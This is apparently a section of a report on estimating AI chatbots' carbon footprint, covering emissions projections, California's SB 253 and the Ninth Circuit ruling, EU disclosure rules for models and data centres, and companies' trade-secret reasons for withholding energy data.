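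The IEA models the world's stock of servers from shipments, how much power each type draws and how heavily it is used, then projects the stock forward. *Why OpenAI's Climate Impact is a Human Rights Issue* (Nowak and van Veen, 2026) summarises the IEA's latest figures, from November 2026, as showing data centres' electricity use doubling by the end of the decade and their emissions rising 70% within four years. If both changes cover the same period, emissions per kilowatt-hour would fall by about 15%. The IEA attributes three-quarters of the growth in electricity use to AI of all kinds, but its projection has no separate figure for chatbots.

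Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues (2025) project in *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* that new AI servers in the United States could add 24–44 million tonnes of CO2e a year. (Guidi and colleagues' preprint cites the same range as emissions "between 2024 and 2030", which readers could mistake for a total for the whole period.) Counting only AI servers excludes web hosting and storage, but the estimate still combines chatbots with training, and only the companies' job records could separate the two.

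### Projections for single companies and new sites

Some projections are based on construction plans. Jalopnik's *Analysis Shows All Those Data Centers Under Construction* describes a *Financial Times* analysis in which the 60 biggest data centres that leading US tech companies are building would emit 101.5 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. That is about four times the Harvard total, with a seventh as many sites. A big increase is plausible because the new campuses are far larger and many will burn gas on site. But such projections depend on whether companies finish the data centres they have announced and how heavily they use the chips, both of which are still uncertain.

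Leitmotiv's projection for OpenAI, 116 million tonnes between 2026 and 2030, is the most relevant to chatbots because OpenAI does little besides AI. Nowak and van Veen give the figure as 115.78 million, which is too precise for a five-year forecast of a fast-growing company, and their article doesn't explain the method. They also have a stake in the number, since van Veen co-founded Leitmotiv and both men's organisations are behind the complaint to the UN that cites it.

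If the projection's average of 23 million tonnes a year came entirely from electricity on the average US grid, OpenAI would be using about 68 terawatt-hours a year, an average draw of nearly 8 gigawatts over the five years. The projection therefore depends mostly on how much computing capacity OpenAI will be running by the end of the decade. A one-year delay in the largest sites, or a change in how they get their power, would shift it by many millions of tonnes.

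Very little of Leitmotiv's projection comes from the text prompts that most people type into ChatGPT. At Altman's 0.34 watt-hours per prompt and 2.5 billion prompts a day, a year of these prompts causes about 0.1 million tonnes of emissions on the average US grid, less than half a percent of Leitmotiv's yearly average. Even ten times as many prompts would make up under 5%. The 116 million tonnes mostly covers training, agents, business customers and capacity that OpenAI hopes to fill, so it is misleading as a footprint for ChatGPT. Altman's figure doesn't refute the projection, because it leaves all of that out.

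## California's emissions reporting law

Leitmotiv had to project OpenAI's emissions because OpenAI has never published its own figures. A California law, SB 253, was meant to fill gaps like this one by requiring large companies, both private and listed, to report their emissions every year. The first reports were due on 10 November 2026, but the day before, a federal appeals court ruled against the part of the law most likely to cover emissions from rented servers.

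### Who has to report, and what

SB 253, the Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act of 2023, applies to companies formed in the United States that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Marketplace reported that about 2,500 companies meet these criteria. According to Deloitte's *California Climate Legislation Update*, a company counts as doing business in California if its main office is there or if it has enough sales there, which in 2024 meant about $735,000. Mistral and DeepSeek are foreign companies, so the law doesn't cover them unless they have an American subsidiary with more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

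Each company must report its Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions for the previous fiscal year, following the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. The law would have added Scope 3 emissions from 2027. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-quality regulator, runs the programme. The fine for not complying is at most $500,000 a year, which is very small for a company of OpenAI's size.

The law counts emissions wherever they occur. CARB's July 2026 draft of the regulation, *California Climate Disclosures*, defines both scopes "regardless of location", so emissions from SpaceX's gas turbines near Memphis count. The draft also lets a parent company file one report for its whole group, so SpaceX could combine emissions from its AI data centres, rockets and satellites in one total.

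The law requires companies to report annual totals but not to break them down by product, so it can't provide a figure for a chatbot. It adds very little for Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, because they can submit the sustainability reports they already publish. CARB's first-year guidance, *California Corporate Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2026), encourages companies to explain their methods and their organisational boundaries, meaning which operations they count as their own. The explanation of boundaries is the most useful optional item for an AI developer to include, since it would show whether the total covers rented servers.

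Companies could also choose which grid emission factors to use in 2026. Most use eGRID, a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) database, but the EPA was late with the 2024 edition. CARB accepted the 2023 edition, a 2024 version that an outside group generated from the EPA's public code, or another credible source. Two companies using the same amount of power on the same grid could therefore report somewhat different emissions.

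Anthropic may not have had to report in 2026. The law's test is revenue in the previous fiscal year, but CARB uses the lower of the previous two years' revenue, which for a first report means 2024 or 2025. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) as $87 million in January 2024 and $1 billion in December, so its actual revenue for 2024 was probably well under $1 billion. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was preparing to comply, and it will almost certainly be over the threshold for reports due in 2027.

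### A deadline that kept moving

The law required the first reports in 2026 and let CARB set the exact date. Companies had expected the date to be 30 June, but Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of Climate-Related Financial Risk Act Disclosure Obligation* (2025) reported that CARB moved it to 10 August at a workshop in November 2025. The agency later changed the date again.

| Date | Event |
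|---|---|
| 5 December 2024 | CARB says it will not penalise incomplete first reports from companies that make a good-faith effort |
| 18 November 2025 | CARB proposes 10 August 2026 as the deadline |
| 26 February 2026 | CARB's board approves the regulation |
| 24 June 2026 | CARB withdraws the regulation from legal review to make changes, including a deadline of 10 November |
| 12 October 2026 | The state's Office of Administrative Law approves the revised regulation, which takes effect that day |
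| 10 November 2026 | First Scope 1 and 2 reports due |

CARB (2026) said the last postponement would give companies more time after the regulation's formal adoption, and they got 29 days. The reports still cover the same period, which for most companies is 2025, so the delays made the figures older by the time they are reported. This matters because the industry is growing so fast.

The California Air Resources Board (CARB) relaxed the requirements for the first year of reporting. According to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026), a company that had Scope 1 and 2 data on 5 December 2024, or was collecting it by then, could submit an existing report or fill in CARB's template. A company that had no data and was not collecting any could instead send a letter saying so. CARB recommended that such companies do this, and several had sent letters by September.

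A company could use the letter option if it had not started collecting emissions data by December 2024, even if it could measure its emissions by November 2026. If OpenAI or Anthropic qualified, it could have complied without publishing any figures. Both were working on emissions reporting in August 2026, but neither has said when it began.

SB 253 also requires assurance, an independent check of the figures. It requires "limited" assurance from 2026, in which the checker looks for signs that something is wrong, and "reasonable" assurance from 2030, which is closer to a financial audit. CARB waived the requirement for the first year, although it told companies that already had an assurance report to include it. Any figure an AI startup filed in November may therefore not have been independently checked.

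### The case against the law, and for it

In January 2024, the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, joined the California Chamber of Commerce and other groups in suing over SB 253 and a companion law, SB 261, which requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report the financial risks they face from climate change. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the groups argued that the laws compel speech in violation of the First Amendment, that the federal Clean Air Act overrides them, and that they unduly burden trade between states. The appeal depended on the First Amendment claim.

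The Chamber argued that the laws force companies to publish the state's preferred views on climate change. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025), it also argued that investors' "curiosity" can't justify compelled speech, and that nobody had shown that the laws would meaningfully cut emissions or that corporate deception was widespread. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Welcomes Decision to Pause California Climate Disclosure Law* (2025), its chief litigator complained of "massive compliance costs" for companies and their supply chains, and said one state should not be able to impose such a burden.

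California justified the law by arguing that investors need accurate emissions data that companies would otherwise keep to themselves, that reporting leads companies to cut emissions, and that some companies mislead the public about their environmental record. Mary Nichols, a former head of CARB, told Marketplace she hoped that publishing the data would pressure companies to clean up.

Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors and companies on sustainability, sided with the state. The Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez* lists its October 2025 brief, and on the day of the ruling Ceres reaffirmed its support for both laws, including the parts the court had ruled against.

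The Chamber's complaint about cost is much stronger for Scope 3 than for Scopes 1 and 2, because a company has its own fuel and electricity bills but has to ask its suppliers for Scope 3 data or estimate it. The complaint about investor curiosity looks weak for AI companies in particular. Electricity is one of their main constraints, and a shareholder might reasonably want to know how much of it comes from gas turbines that could face new permits or carbon rules.

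### What the Ninth Circuit decided

In August 2025, a trial court refused to block either law while the case continued. In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused SB 261 but not SB 253 while it considered the appeal. It ruled on the appeal on 9 November 2026. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the majority and Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part.

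The panel first had to decide what kind of speech an emissions report is. American courts protect commercial speech less than other speech, so a state can more easily require it. The majority classified Scope 1 and 2 reports as commercial speech because they state facts about a company's own operations and are relevant to decisions to invest in it. It compared the reports to "product warnings in capital markets".

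The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial state interest. It accepted the state's interests in informing investors and cutting emissions. For the interest in cutting emissions, it relied on studies that found that emissions fell by about 7–8% under mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting. It rejected the argument about misleading advertising because the record didn't show that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead people. It also rejected the chambers' suggestions that California should have covered only listed companies or estimated the emissions itself.

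A 7–8% reduction would be hard to detect in the AI industry. The big technology companies have reported their emissions for years, and their totals rose by 16% to 45% in the latest year. Emissions might have risen even faster without reporting, but disclosure alone probably won't reverse the trend.

Scope 3 reporting failed at the first step because the majority held that the reports concern "diffuse third-party conduct in the value chain" and so are not commercial speech. The state then had to meet strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it. Suppliers and customers hold the data, so a company would have to collect it from them or use industry averages and other proxies. The court thought neither method was accurate enough to justify compelling the reports when the state could encourage voluntary reporting or make its own estimates. It also found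 the link between Scope 3 emissions and investors' decisions too remote, and said California had offered no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

SB 261 failed too, because it requires companies to make predictions and judgments about climate policy rather than report facts.

The ruling is preliminary. The judges decided only that the challengers were likely to win on next year's Scope 3 reports, not that the reports "are illegal", as Marketplace told its audience. Both sides can still present their full case to the trial court. WilmerHale expected a request, due around 23 November, for a rehearing by a larger panel, and thought the case could go to the Supreme Court.

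The trial court must also decide whether Scope 3 is severable, meaning whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without it. If it can't, the court could block Scope 1 and 2 reporting as well. CARB's regulation has a severability clause, but that clause applies to the regulation, not to SB 253 itself.

### Where rented servers would appear

OpenAI and Anthropic can often class rented servers as Scope 3, so their California reports may leave out most of the electricity that runs their models. In August 2026, Raimonde and Maxwell thought this might let the two companies delay reporting most of their emissions until 2027. The ruling made that possible one-year delay indefinite.

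The gap between reported and total emissions could be enormous. Suppose a developer's offices use 20 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year and its rented servers draw 500 megawatts around the clock, or 4,380 gigawatt-hours a year. On the average US grid, the offices would cause about 6,800 tonnes of CO2e a year and the servers about 1.5 million. If the developer classed the servers as Scope 3, its California report would cover only the offices, less than half a percent of the total, and still be correct.

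The main firms that rent out the servers are also large American companies, so most of the missing electricity should still appear in their reports, but it will be hard to find there.

| Developer | Where its models' electricity could appear | What hides the chatbot's share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reports from Microsoft and other server owners | Totals that include other customers and the owners' own services |
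| Anthropic | Reports from Amazon, SpaceX and other server owners | The same, plus Amazon's warehouses and deliveries |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX's report, with gas turbines under Scope 1 if SpaceX operates them | Rockets, satellites and the computing SpaceX rents to Anthropic |
| Google | The report from its parent company, Alphabet | Search, YouTube, advertising and cloud customers |

Some electricity use could go unreported under SB 253 because a data-centre owner with less than $1 billion in revenue doesn't have to report. The law also has the same gap as the Protocol, since two companies can define control differently so that neither counts the power in Scope 2.

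The court's reasons for rejecting Scope 3 reporting apply poorly to rented AI servers. The court had in mind a requirement covering everything from suppliers' factories to customers' use of products, with data scattered among thousands of firms. An AI developer rents servers from a handful of companies that closely meter their electricity use. The emissions are closely tied to the developer's business, since running those servers is most of what it does. The court's alternative, state-made estimates, would also work poorly because California would need the same undisclosed data that university researchers lack.

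A law covering only electricity used in rented data centres might therefore survive a legal challenge that SB 253's Scope 3 requirement did not. Morrison Foerster notes that California's legislature may propose new climate disclosure legislation in 2027, but nobody appears to have suggested such a law.

A change to the Protocol could have a similar effect without a new law. Its working group has been considering a new definition of operational control. If that definition put dedicated rented clusters in the renter's Scope 2, their electricity might fall under the part of SB 253 that the court left in force. That would depend on how CARB writes its rules for 2027 onwards. In July 2026 CARB said it intended those rules to mirror the Protocol, and it proposed starting Scope 3 reporting with five categories. Even if a higher court revives Scope 3 reporting, that first stage would improve estimates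 for chatbots only if the five categories include those in which companies count rented computing.

### What the AI companies filed

Web and news searches on 6 December 2026 found no SB 253 report or emissions figure from OpenAI or Anthropic. The searches did not include the names of SpaceX or its AI arm, or cover the submissions CARB had received, so they don't show that any company missed the deadline. Marketplace's account of the first filings, published six days after the deadline, gave no figures for any AI company.

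There are several ordinary explanations for the lack of public reports. Companies could email their reports to CARB, and CARB's main page for the programme, *Corporate Disclosure of Climate Data*, still directed them to do so shortly before the deadline. OpenAI or Anthropic may have filed a report, or a letter with no numbers, that CARB has not yet posted. Anthropic may not have had to file anything. According to Deloitte's *California Air Resources Board Releases Resources Related to SB 253 Reporting*, CARB will publish what companies enter on its online platform, apart from contact details, so at least some of these possibilities should be easy to check later.

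When OpenAI publishes a report, the size of its emissions total will be the first clue to what it covers. The earlier estimate based on Altman's figure is that ChatGPT's text prompts alone cause roughly 100,000 tonnes of CO2e a year, so a location-based total of a few thousand tonnes would mean OpenAI had left out the servers. A total in the millions of tonnes would mean it had included at least some of them. If OpenAI also said which data centres it had counted, that total would give outsiders their first company-reported limit on ChatGPT's emissions.

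## European reporting rules

The European Union has three laws that require companies to report data relevant to AI's energy use. The AI Act covers individual models, the Energy Efficiency Directive covers data-centre buildings, and the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive covers whole companies. Together they require much more data than California's SB 253, including some figures that AI developers have never published. However, most of the figures that would help estimate a chatbot's environmental impact go to officials, who must keep them confidential.

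### The AI Act: energy use of each model

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act* lists OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama as examples of such models. Article 53 requires the developer to write technical documentation for each model and keep it up to date. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to document older ones. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they are among the most capable, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk".

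Annex XI of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires the documentation to include the computation used in training, the training time and the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A developer that doesn't know the energy consumption can estimate it from the computing resources it used. This estimate should be far better than an outsider's, because the developer knows which chips it used and for how long. The Annex doesn't require developers to meter energy use, and one total per model is enough. White & Case's summary mentions a "breakdown" of energy consumption, which the Annex doesn't require.

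The Annex covers energy but not emissions or location. Training OLMo 2 caused about eleven times the emissions per kilowatt-hour that training BLOOM did, so an official with only the energy figure could badly misjudge the emissions.

The developer keeps the documentation and provides it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. Officials must treat it as confidential. Businesses that build products on the model get a shorter document, specified in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, which covers the model's intended tasks, licence and technical requirements, but not its energy use. The public is not entitled to either document.

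The Act doesn't make clear whether "energy consumption of the model" includes inference. Llopis-Garcia thinks it mainly covers training and development. The item appears under a heading about the development process, right after training computation and training time, and the fallback refers to computing resources. But the wording doesn't mention training, while another annex of the Act specifies training where it covers only that. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI but left Article 53 and Annex XI unchanged.

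The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, partly answers the question. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes a documentation form with an energy section that covers both stages, but in different units:

- **Training:** the energy used, in megawatt-hours, measured or estimated. If a developer can't estimate it because a cloud or hardware company hasn't supplied essential information, it has to state what is missing.
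- **Inference:** the number of calculations the model needs for a benchmark task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. The form doesn't ask for energy.

The form covers only calculations because the energy used in inference also depends on the chips, the batch size and how busy the servers are, which aren't properties of the model. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves out the factors that outsiders find hardest to estimate. Not every developer has agreed to use the form. When the Code came out in 2025, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, though both still have to comply with Article 53.

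The Commission has the power to specify how developers measure energy. It has commissioned a study on measuring energy use in training and inference, and consulted on it, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. The study is meant to support a measurement framework for the Act and possibly an energy and emissions label for AI. A label showing energy per task would fill a gap left by the documentation duty, but the Commission has not committed to introducing a label.

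### The Energy Efficiency Directive: a database of buildings

The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires reports from data centres in the EU whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. That threshold is low for AI, since about 50 of the eight-chip servers in Jegham and colleagues' estimate would reach it. The company that runs the data centre has to report, even if another company owns the software running there.

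The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024). Operators had to send their first reports to a European database by 15 September 2024. Since 2025 the deadline has been 15 May, for data on the previous calendar year. The main items are:

- the site's location, owner and operator
- the energy used by the whole site and by its computing equipment
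- the water that entered the site, and how much of it was drinking water
- renewable energy, split into certificates, long-term contracts and on-site generation
- waste heat reused elsewhere
- server capacity, storage capacity and data traffic

Emissions are not on the list, but anyone with the location and the energy use could estimate them from the grid's carbon intensity.

The public sees only totals and averages for each country and the EU as a whole. These include the number of reporting data centres, their combined energy and water use, and their average PUE. Averages for a type or size of data centre appear only if the group has at least three sites. The largest size category starts at 10 megawatts, so a 1,000-megawatt AI campus would be grouped with an 11-megawatt site.

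Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, an investigation for the journalism group Investigate Europe, found that only 36% of eligible data centres, about 770, had reported any data. The published totals therefore leave out most eligible sites, and they can't safely be scaled up because the operators that reported may not be typical. The Commission also considered only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable.

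#### Who asked for the confidentiality clause

Article 5(5) of the regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep all information about individual data centres confidential. The Commission's first draft, in December 2023, did not include this clause but said that the data should be published in aggregated form. In early 2024 Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each proposed adding the same article. Schmidt and Joyner found that the final text, published that March, followed it almost word for word. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* compares the two texts and finds that an introductory paragraph of the regulation also closely matches Microsoft's wording.

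The clause goes further than the first draft by classing the data as commercially sensitive under the EU's rules on access to documents and environmental information. Without the clause, a journalist or a resident near a data centre could have requested the records, and officials would have had to consider the request on its merits. In early 2025 a senior Commission official emailed national authorities reminding them that they had to keep the data confidential.

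Ten legal scholars told Investigate Europe that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. One concern was the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty that gives the public access to environmental information. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam argued that officials should decide case by case which data deserves protection. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to scrap the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

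The Commission responded that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. That is a fair defence of publishing only aggregates, since the directive itself requires the database to be public "on an aggregated level", but it doesn't explain the broader clause. Microsoft said it supported more transparency around data centres and was taking steps to be more open while protecting confidential business information.

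Article 5(5) restricts only officials, so operators such as Microsoft or Google could publish their own submissions at any time. The directive expects operators to make the information public themselves, except where trade secret and confidentiality laws protect it. That exception gives operators wide latitude to withhold data.

#### Why the database can't isolate AI

Even if the Commission published every report, researchers couldn't tell how much of the electricity went to AI. Operators report one energy figure for all the computing equipment on a site, whether it runs a chatbot, stores a bank's records or streams films.

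Operators report only one measure of what their servers can do, a capacity figure from an industry performance test called SERT. The test mainly measures ordinary processors and memory, and operators may look up the result by processor model. The regulation has no item for accelerators, so the reported capacity of a server with eight H100s would mainly reflect its ordinary processors, although the accelerators use most of the power.

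Someone with access to the individual reports could still guess which sites mostly run AI. A site that used a lot of electricity for its rated server capacity would probably be full of accelerators. The guess would be rough, because operators only have to report capacity for servers installed since the regulation took effect. It also wouldn't distinguish training from inference, or one company's models from another's.

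In a co-location data centre, where tenants share a building, the operator may need them to supply the figures for their own servers. The regulation lets the operator collect these figures through an anonymous internal system, so it could submit a correct total without knowing how much each tenant used.

#### Public labels from 2027

The public should soon get some information about individual data centres. On 21 September 2026 the European Commission released its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), which gives each site over 500 kilowatts a label. According to the Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had two months to examine the regulation before it could enter into force.

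Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the July draft of the scheme. Each label would grade a site's PUE and water use from A to G and show where its energy comes from, whether it can help balance the grid and how ready it is to reuse waste heat. The first labels would be due by 15 August 2027. A site would need a PUE of 1.15 or less to get an A, and water use above 1 litre per kilowatt-hour would get a G. A data centre that matched Google's worldwide averages (a PUE of 1.09 and 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour) would therefore get an A for PUE and a G for water.

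The labels would be useful to people who live near a data centre, especially where water is scarce, but would do little to improve chatbot estimates, which don't depend much on PUE. Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticised the label in the March draft for not addressing the efficiency of the computing equipment itself, and the July draft left that for a review due by the end of 2028.

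The Commission also plans to propose minimum performance standards for data centres in the second quarter of 2027, according to its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). However, its wider plans may add no new compulsory commitments, according to a leaked draft that Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) reported on in November.

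### The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive: company totals

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) requires companies to publish company-wide figures in their annual management reports. An amending directive, Omnibus I, in force since 18 March 2026, limited it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. This cut the number of companies covered by more than 80%, according to EY's *EU Sustainability Developments* (2026). National governments have until 19 March 2027 to put the change into their own laws.

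Those thresholds apply to EU companies, including the European subsidiaries of American ones. A subsidiary that sells ChatGPT subscriptions could have a huge turnover but fewer than 1,000 staff. Starting with the 2028 financial year, a separate part of the law covers non-EU groups with more than €450 million of EU turnover and a large enough subsidiary or branch there. EFRAG (2026), which drafts the EU's sustainability reporting standards, has a separate set for these groups, called ESRS-40a. The rules for non-EU groups are probably more important for the American companies behind the best-known chatbots.

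In July 2026 the Commission adopted simpler versions of the main standards. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) makes them compulsory from the 2027 financial year and optional for 2026, so most companies will first use them in reports published in 2028. The climate standard, EFRAG's *ESRS E1* (2026), applies where climate change is a material issue for the company. It asks for:

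- total energy use, split into fossil, nuclear and renewable sources
- Scope 1 emissions
- Scope 2 emissions by both the location-based and market-based methods
- Scope 3 emissions for each significant category
- within purchased goods and services, the emissions from cloud computing and data-centre services, "if applicable"

The last item is new, and its value depends on which company is reporting.

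An ordinary business's cloud figure would combine AI with databases, backups, websites and everything else the business runs on rented servers, and the AI part could be tiny. Llopis-Garcia estimates that AI use at a 200-person firm causes 8.5 kilograms of CO2e a year. Fifty programmers using coding agents would cause 2.1 tonnes with a mid-sized model or 8.3 tonnes with a leading one. Even a thousand programmers at the higher rate would cause only 166 tonnes. Adding up customers' reports would therefore not give a usable estimate of a chatbot's footprint, and people who use a chatbot at home don't file reports.

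For an AI developer that rents its servers, the same cloud item could be the most informative number it has ever published, because nearly all of it would come from AI. For OpenAI or Anthropic, it would cover much of what the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Scope 3 removed from California's reports. But the item belongs to the main standards, so it would apply to these two groups only if the standards for non-EU companies included it.

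The accounting rules also let companies report the emissions in other categories. Companies normally set their reporting boundary by financial control, but they may use operational control instead. A developer with a long lease on a dedicated cluster could report its electricity under Scope 2 or leased assets, leaving the cloud figure very low. Readers would have to add several lines to get the total.

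The requirement to use both accounting methods applies only to Scope 2, so for the cloud line, a developer could pass on whatever figure its supplier provides. Suppose the developer reports 100,000 tonnes, and its supplier's emissions per kilowatt-hour match Microsoft's. The servers used about 310 gigawatt-hours if the figure is location-based, and about 1,370 if it is market-based.

Omnibus I also lets companies omit information that could seriously harm their commercial position, and the revised standards tell them not to report most information that isn't material. An AI company might argue that reporting its cloud emissions would reveal how much computing it buys. This argument would be weak for a developer that already announces multi-billion-dollar computing contracts, but stronger for a smaller one.

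The standards require companies to break down their emissions further where appropriate, for example by country or operating segment, but the examples do not include a breakdown by product. Reporting by segment might separate Google's cloud business from its advertising, but Gemini's consumer app would still share a total with other products.

### One chatbot, with every rule obeyed

The table shows who would know each input to the footprint formula for a developer that rents all its servers and falls under all three laws, if every company and authority followed the rules, the new labels were in use, and the developer filled in the Code's form.

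| Input | What the public would know | What only officials could see |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by the chatbot's servers | Nothing specific, only company-wide energy use and cloud emissions | Total electricity at each EU site, for all its users |
| Number of responses | Nothing | Nothing |
| PUE | A grade for each EU site | The exact energy figures behind it |
| Grid carbon intensity | Regional averages, but not which sites the chatbot uses | The same, plus each EU site's clean-energy purchases |
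| Training emissions | Nothing specific | Training energy, but not where it was used |
| Emissions from making hardware | Company-wide or supplier totals, if significant | Nothing more |

A researcher with only the public data could calculate an upper limit on a chatbot's emissions. The hypothetical developer in the California example rented servers that caused about 1.5 million tonnes of CO2e a year. If it reported all of that as cloud emissions, its chatbot could not have caused more. Dividing the total by 2.5 billion prompts a day, the estimate that Hugging Face used for ChatGPT, gives at most 1.6 grams per prompt. Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours per prompt would be about 0.12 grams on the average US grid, so the limit is roughly 14 times the estimate it is supposed to check. The researcher would also need to get the number of prompts elsewhere, because none of the three laws requires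 companies to report it.

The limit would be much more useful for estimating the emissions of the whole service than those of one response. It would rule out some of the larger claims about a developer's total emissions and show whether they were rising from year to year. It still couldn't separate the chatbot's emissions from those of training, research and the models that other businesses pay to use.

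Officials could estimate a chatbot's energy use more closely, but only by combining records collected under different laws. The AI Office could ask how much energy training used, and the Commission's data-centre database would show how much electricity a particular EU site used. If a developer were the only user of a European site and ran only its chatbot there, officials would know almost exactly how much electricity that part of the service used. But a European user's request may run in the United States, and the database doesn't cover sites there.

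The Code's inference figure would also let the AI Office improve on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, which started with a guess about the model's size. If the form gave 20 quadrillion calculations for 100,000 tokens, a 500-token answer would take 100 trillion, the number Epoch AI assumed. With Epoch AI's figures for the chip's speed and power, the answer would use 0.58 watt-hours if the chips ran at 5% of their maximum speed, 0.29 at 10% and 0.15 at 20%. The developer knows which percentage is closest to the real one, but doesn't have to report it on the form.

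## Reasons for secrecy, and what standards and audits could change

AI companies rarely explain in detail why they withhold this data, so the fullest account of their reasons comes from people who want it. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* accepts that a model's energy use, training energy, batch sizes and hardware utilisation all overlap with information that companies have a reasonable interest in protecting. Hardware utilisation, the percentage of full speed at which chips run, shows how well a company packs requests onto them, which its rivals would like to know. The European form leaves this figure out, and most developers are probably glad of that. Companies can also fairly point out that there is no agreed method and that people misread partial figures.

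These reasons are much stronger for some figures than for others, so the useful test is what a competitor could do with each one.

### What a rival could learn

The trade-secret argument would be weak if energy figures revealed only the cost of electricity. The white paper assumes by default that an efficient operator uses 0.96 kilowatt-hours per million output tokens, or about 1.06 with data-centre overhead. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about 11 cents, while the developer of a leading model sells a million output tokens for about $15.

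But electricity use also reveals chip time, which is expensive. Epoch AI estimates 1,050 watts for an H100, so the 1.06 kilowatt-hours used to produce a million tokens is about one hour on one chip. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent (an invented price), a million tokens cost the company about $2 to produce. A rival could then judge how far to undercut the company, and a large customer could judge how hard to bargain.

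The same figure gives a clue to the model's size. A million tokens an hour is about 280 a second. If the chip runs at 10% of its maximum speed, Epoch AI's method implies about 180 billion active parameters. At 5% it implies 90 billion, and at 20%, 360 billion. The energy figure alone isn't enough to determine the size, but a rival who learned that percentage from a former employee could work out the size, or use the size to work out the percentage.

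This calculation needs a recent figure for a named model, so an average across all of a chatbot's models would not work, nor would a figure published after a long delay. The table applies the same test to the figures outsiders most want.

| Figure | What a rival would learn | What outsiders would gain |
|---|---|---|
| A year's electricity for all AI computing, including rented servers | Roughly how much computing the company runs, which its announced contracts already suggest | An upper limit on the chatbot's electricity |
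| Location-based emissions from that electricity | How clean its grids are on average | The average carbon intensity |
| Number of responses in a year | How popular the chatbot is, which user counts already suggest | The N in the footprint formula |
| Mean electricity per response or per token, across all models | Little, if the company runs many models | A sound basis for estimating the total |
| Training emissions per token | Little, since many combinations give the same ratio | The training share of a response |
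| Current electricity per token for a named model | Production cost, and a clue to size | The best estimate of a customer's own use |
| Batch size and utilisation | How the company serves its models | Little, once electricity per token is known |

Companies could publish everything in the first five rows with little commercial harm. The fifth row is a ratio, so a developer could publish it without revealing how much it trained or sold. For example, 10,000 tonnes spread over 100 trillion tokens and 1,000 tonnes spread over 10 trillion tokens both come to 0.1 kilograms per million tokens.

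Publishing an average across models protects Google's data on individual models better than it protects a small developer's. If nearly all of a company's traffic goes to one model, the average is close to the figure for that model. Such a company has a better case for publishing only annual totals.

Delay can also make figures less useful. The white paper recommends that companies refresh their figures within two quarters of the measurement period, because customers need current numbers. Google's figure for a median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, so a figure old enough to be harmless to publish might also be useless to a customer. Annual totals stay useful for much longer, since people mostly use them to follow trends.

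Google's behaviour suggests that the trade-secret objection is not absolute. In July 2025, Brookings, which receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Meta, reported that all three had declined to share how much energy their AI prompts use. Google published its paper the next month. The paper omitted the model names and token counts that a rival would need for the calculation above, which is defensible. Omitting the mean is harder to defend as protecting trade secrets, because a mean across the whole app would have revealed little more than the median did.

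### No agreed method, and misread numbers

Without an agreed method, companies that publish first are at a disadvantage. Mistral's carbon figure is far above Google's largely because of the method Mistral used, but readers who compare the two will probably conclude that Mistral's chatbot is dirtier. A company deciding alone would do better to wait, or to choose the narrowest boundary it can defend. More than a dozen working groups claim to be developing standards for AI emissions, according to the white paper, but no standard had been widely adopted by August 2026.

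This argument doesn't apply to metered totals. Without a new standard, a company can add up the electricity its own data centres used and ask its cloud providers for the rest. It can also publish a narrow and a wide figure side by side, as Google did.

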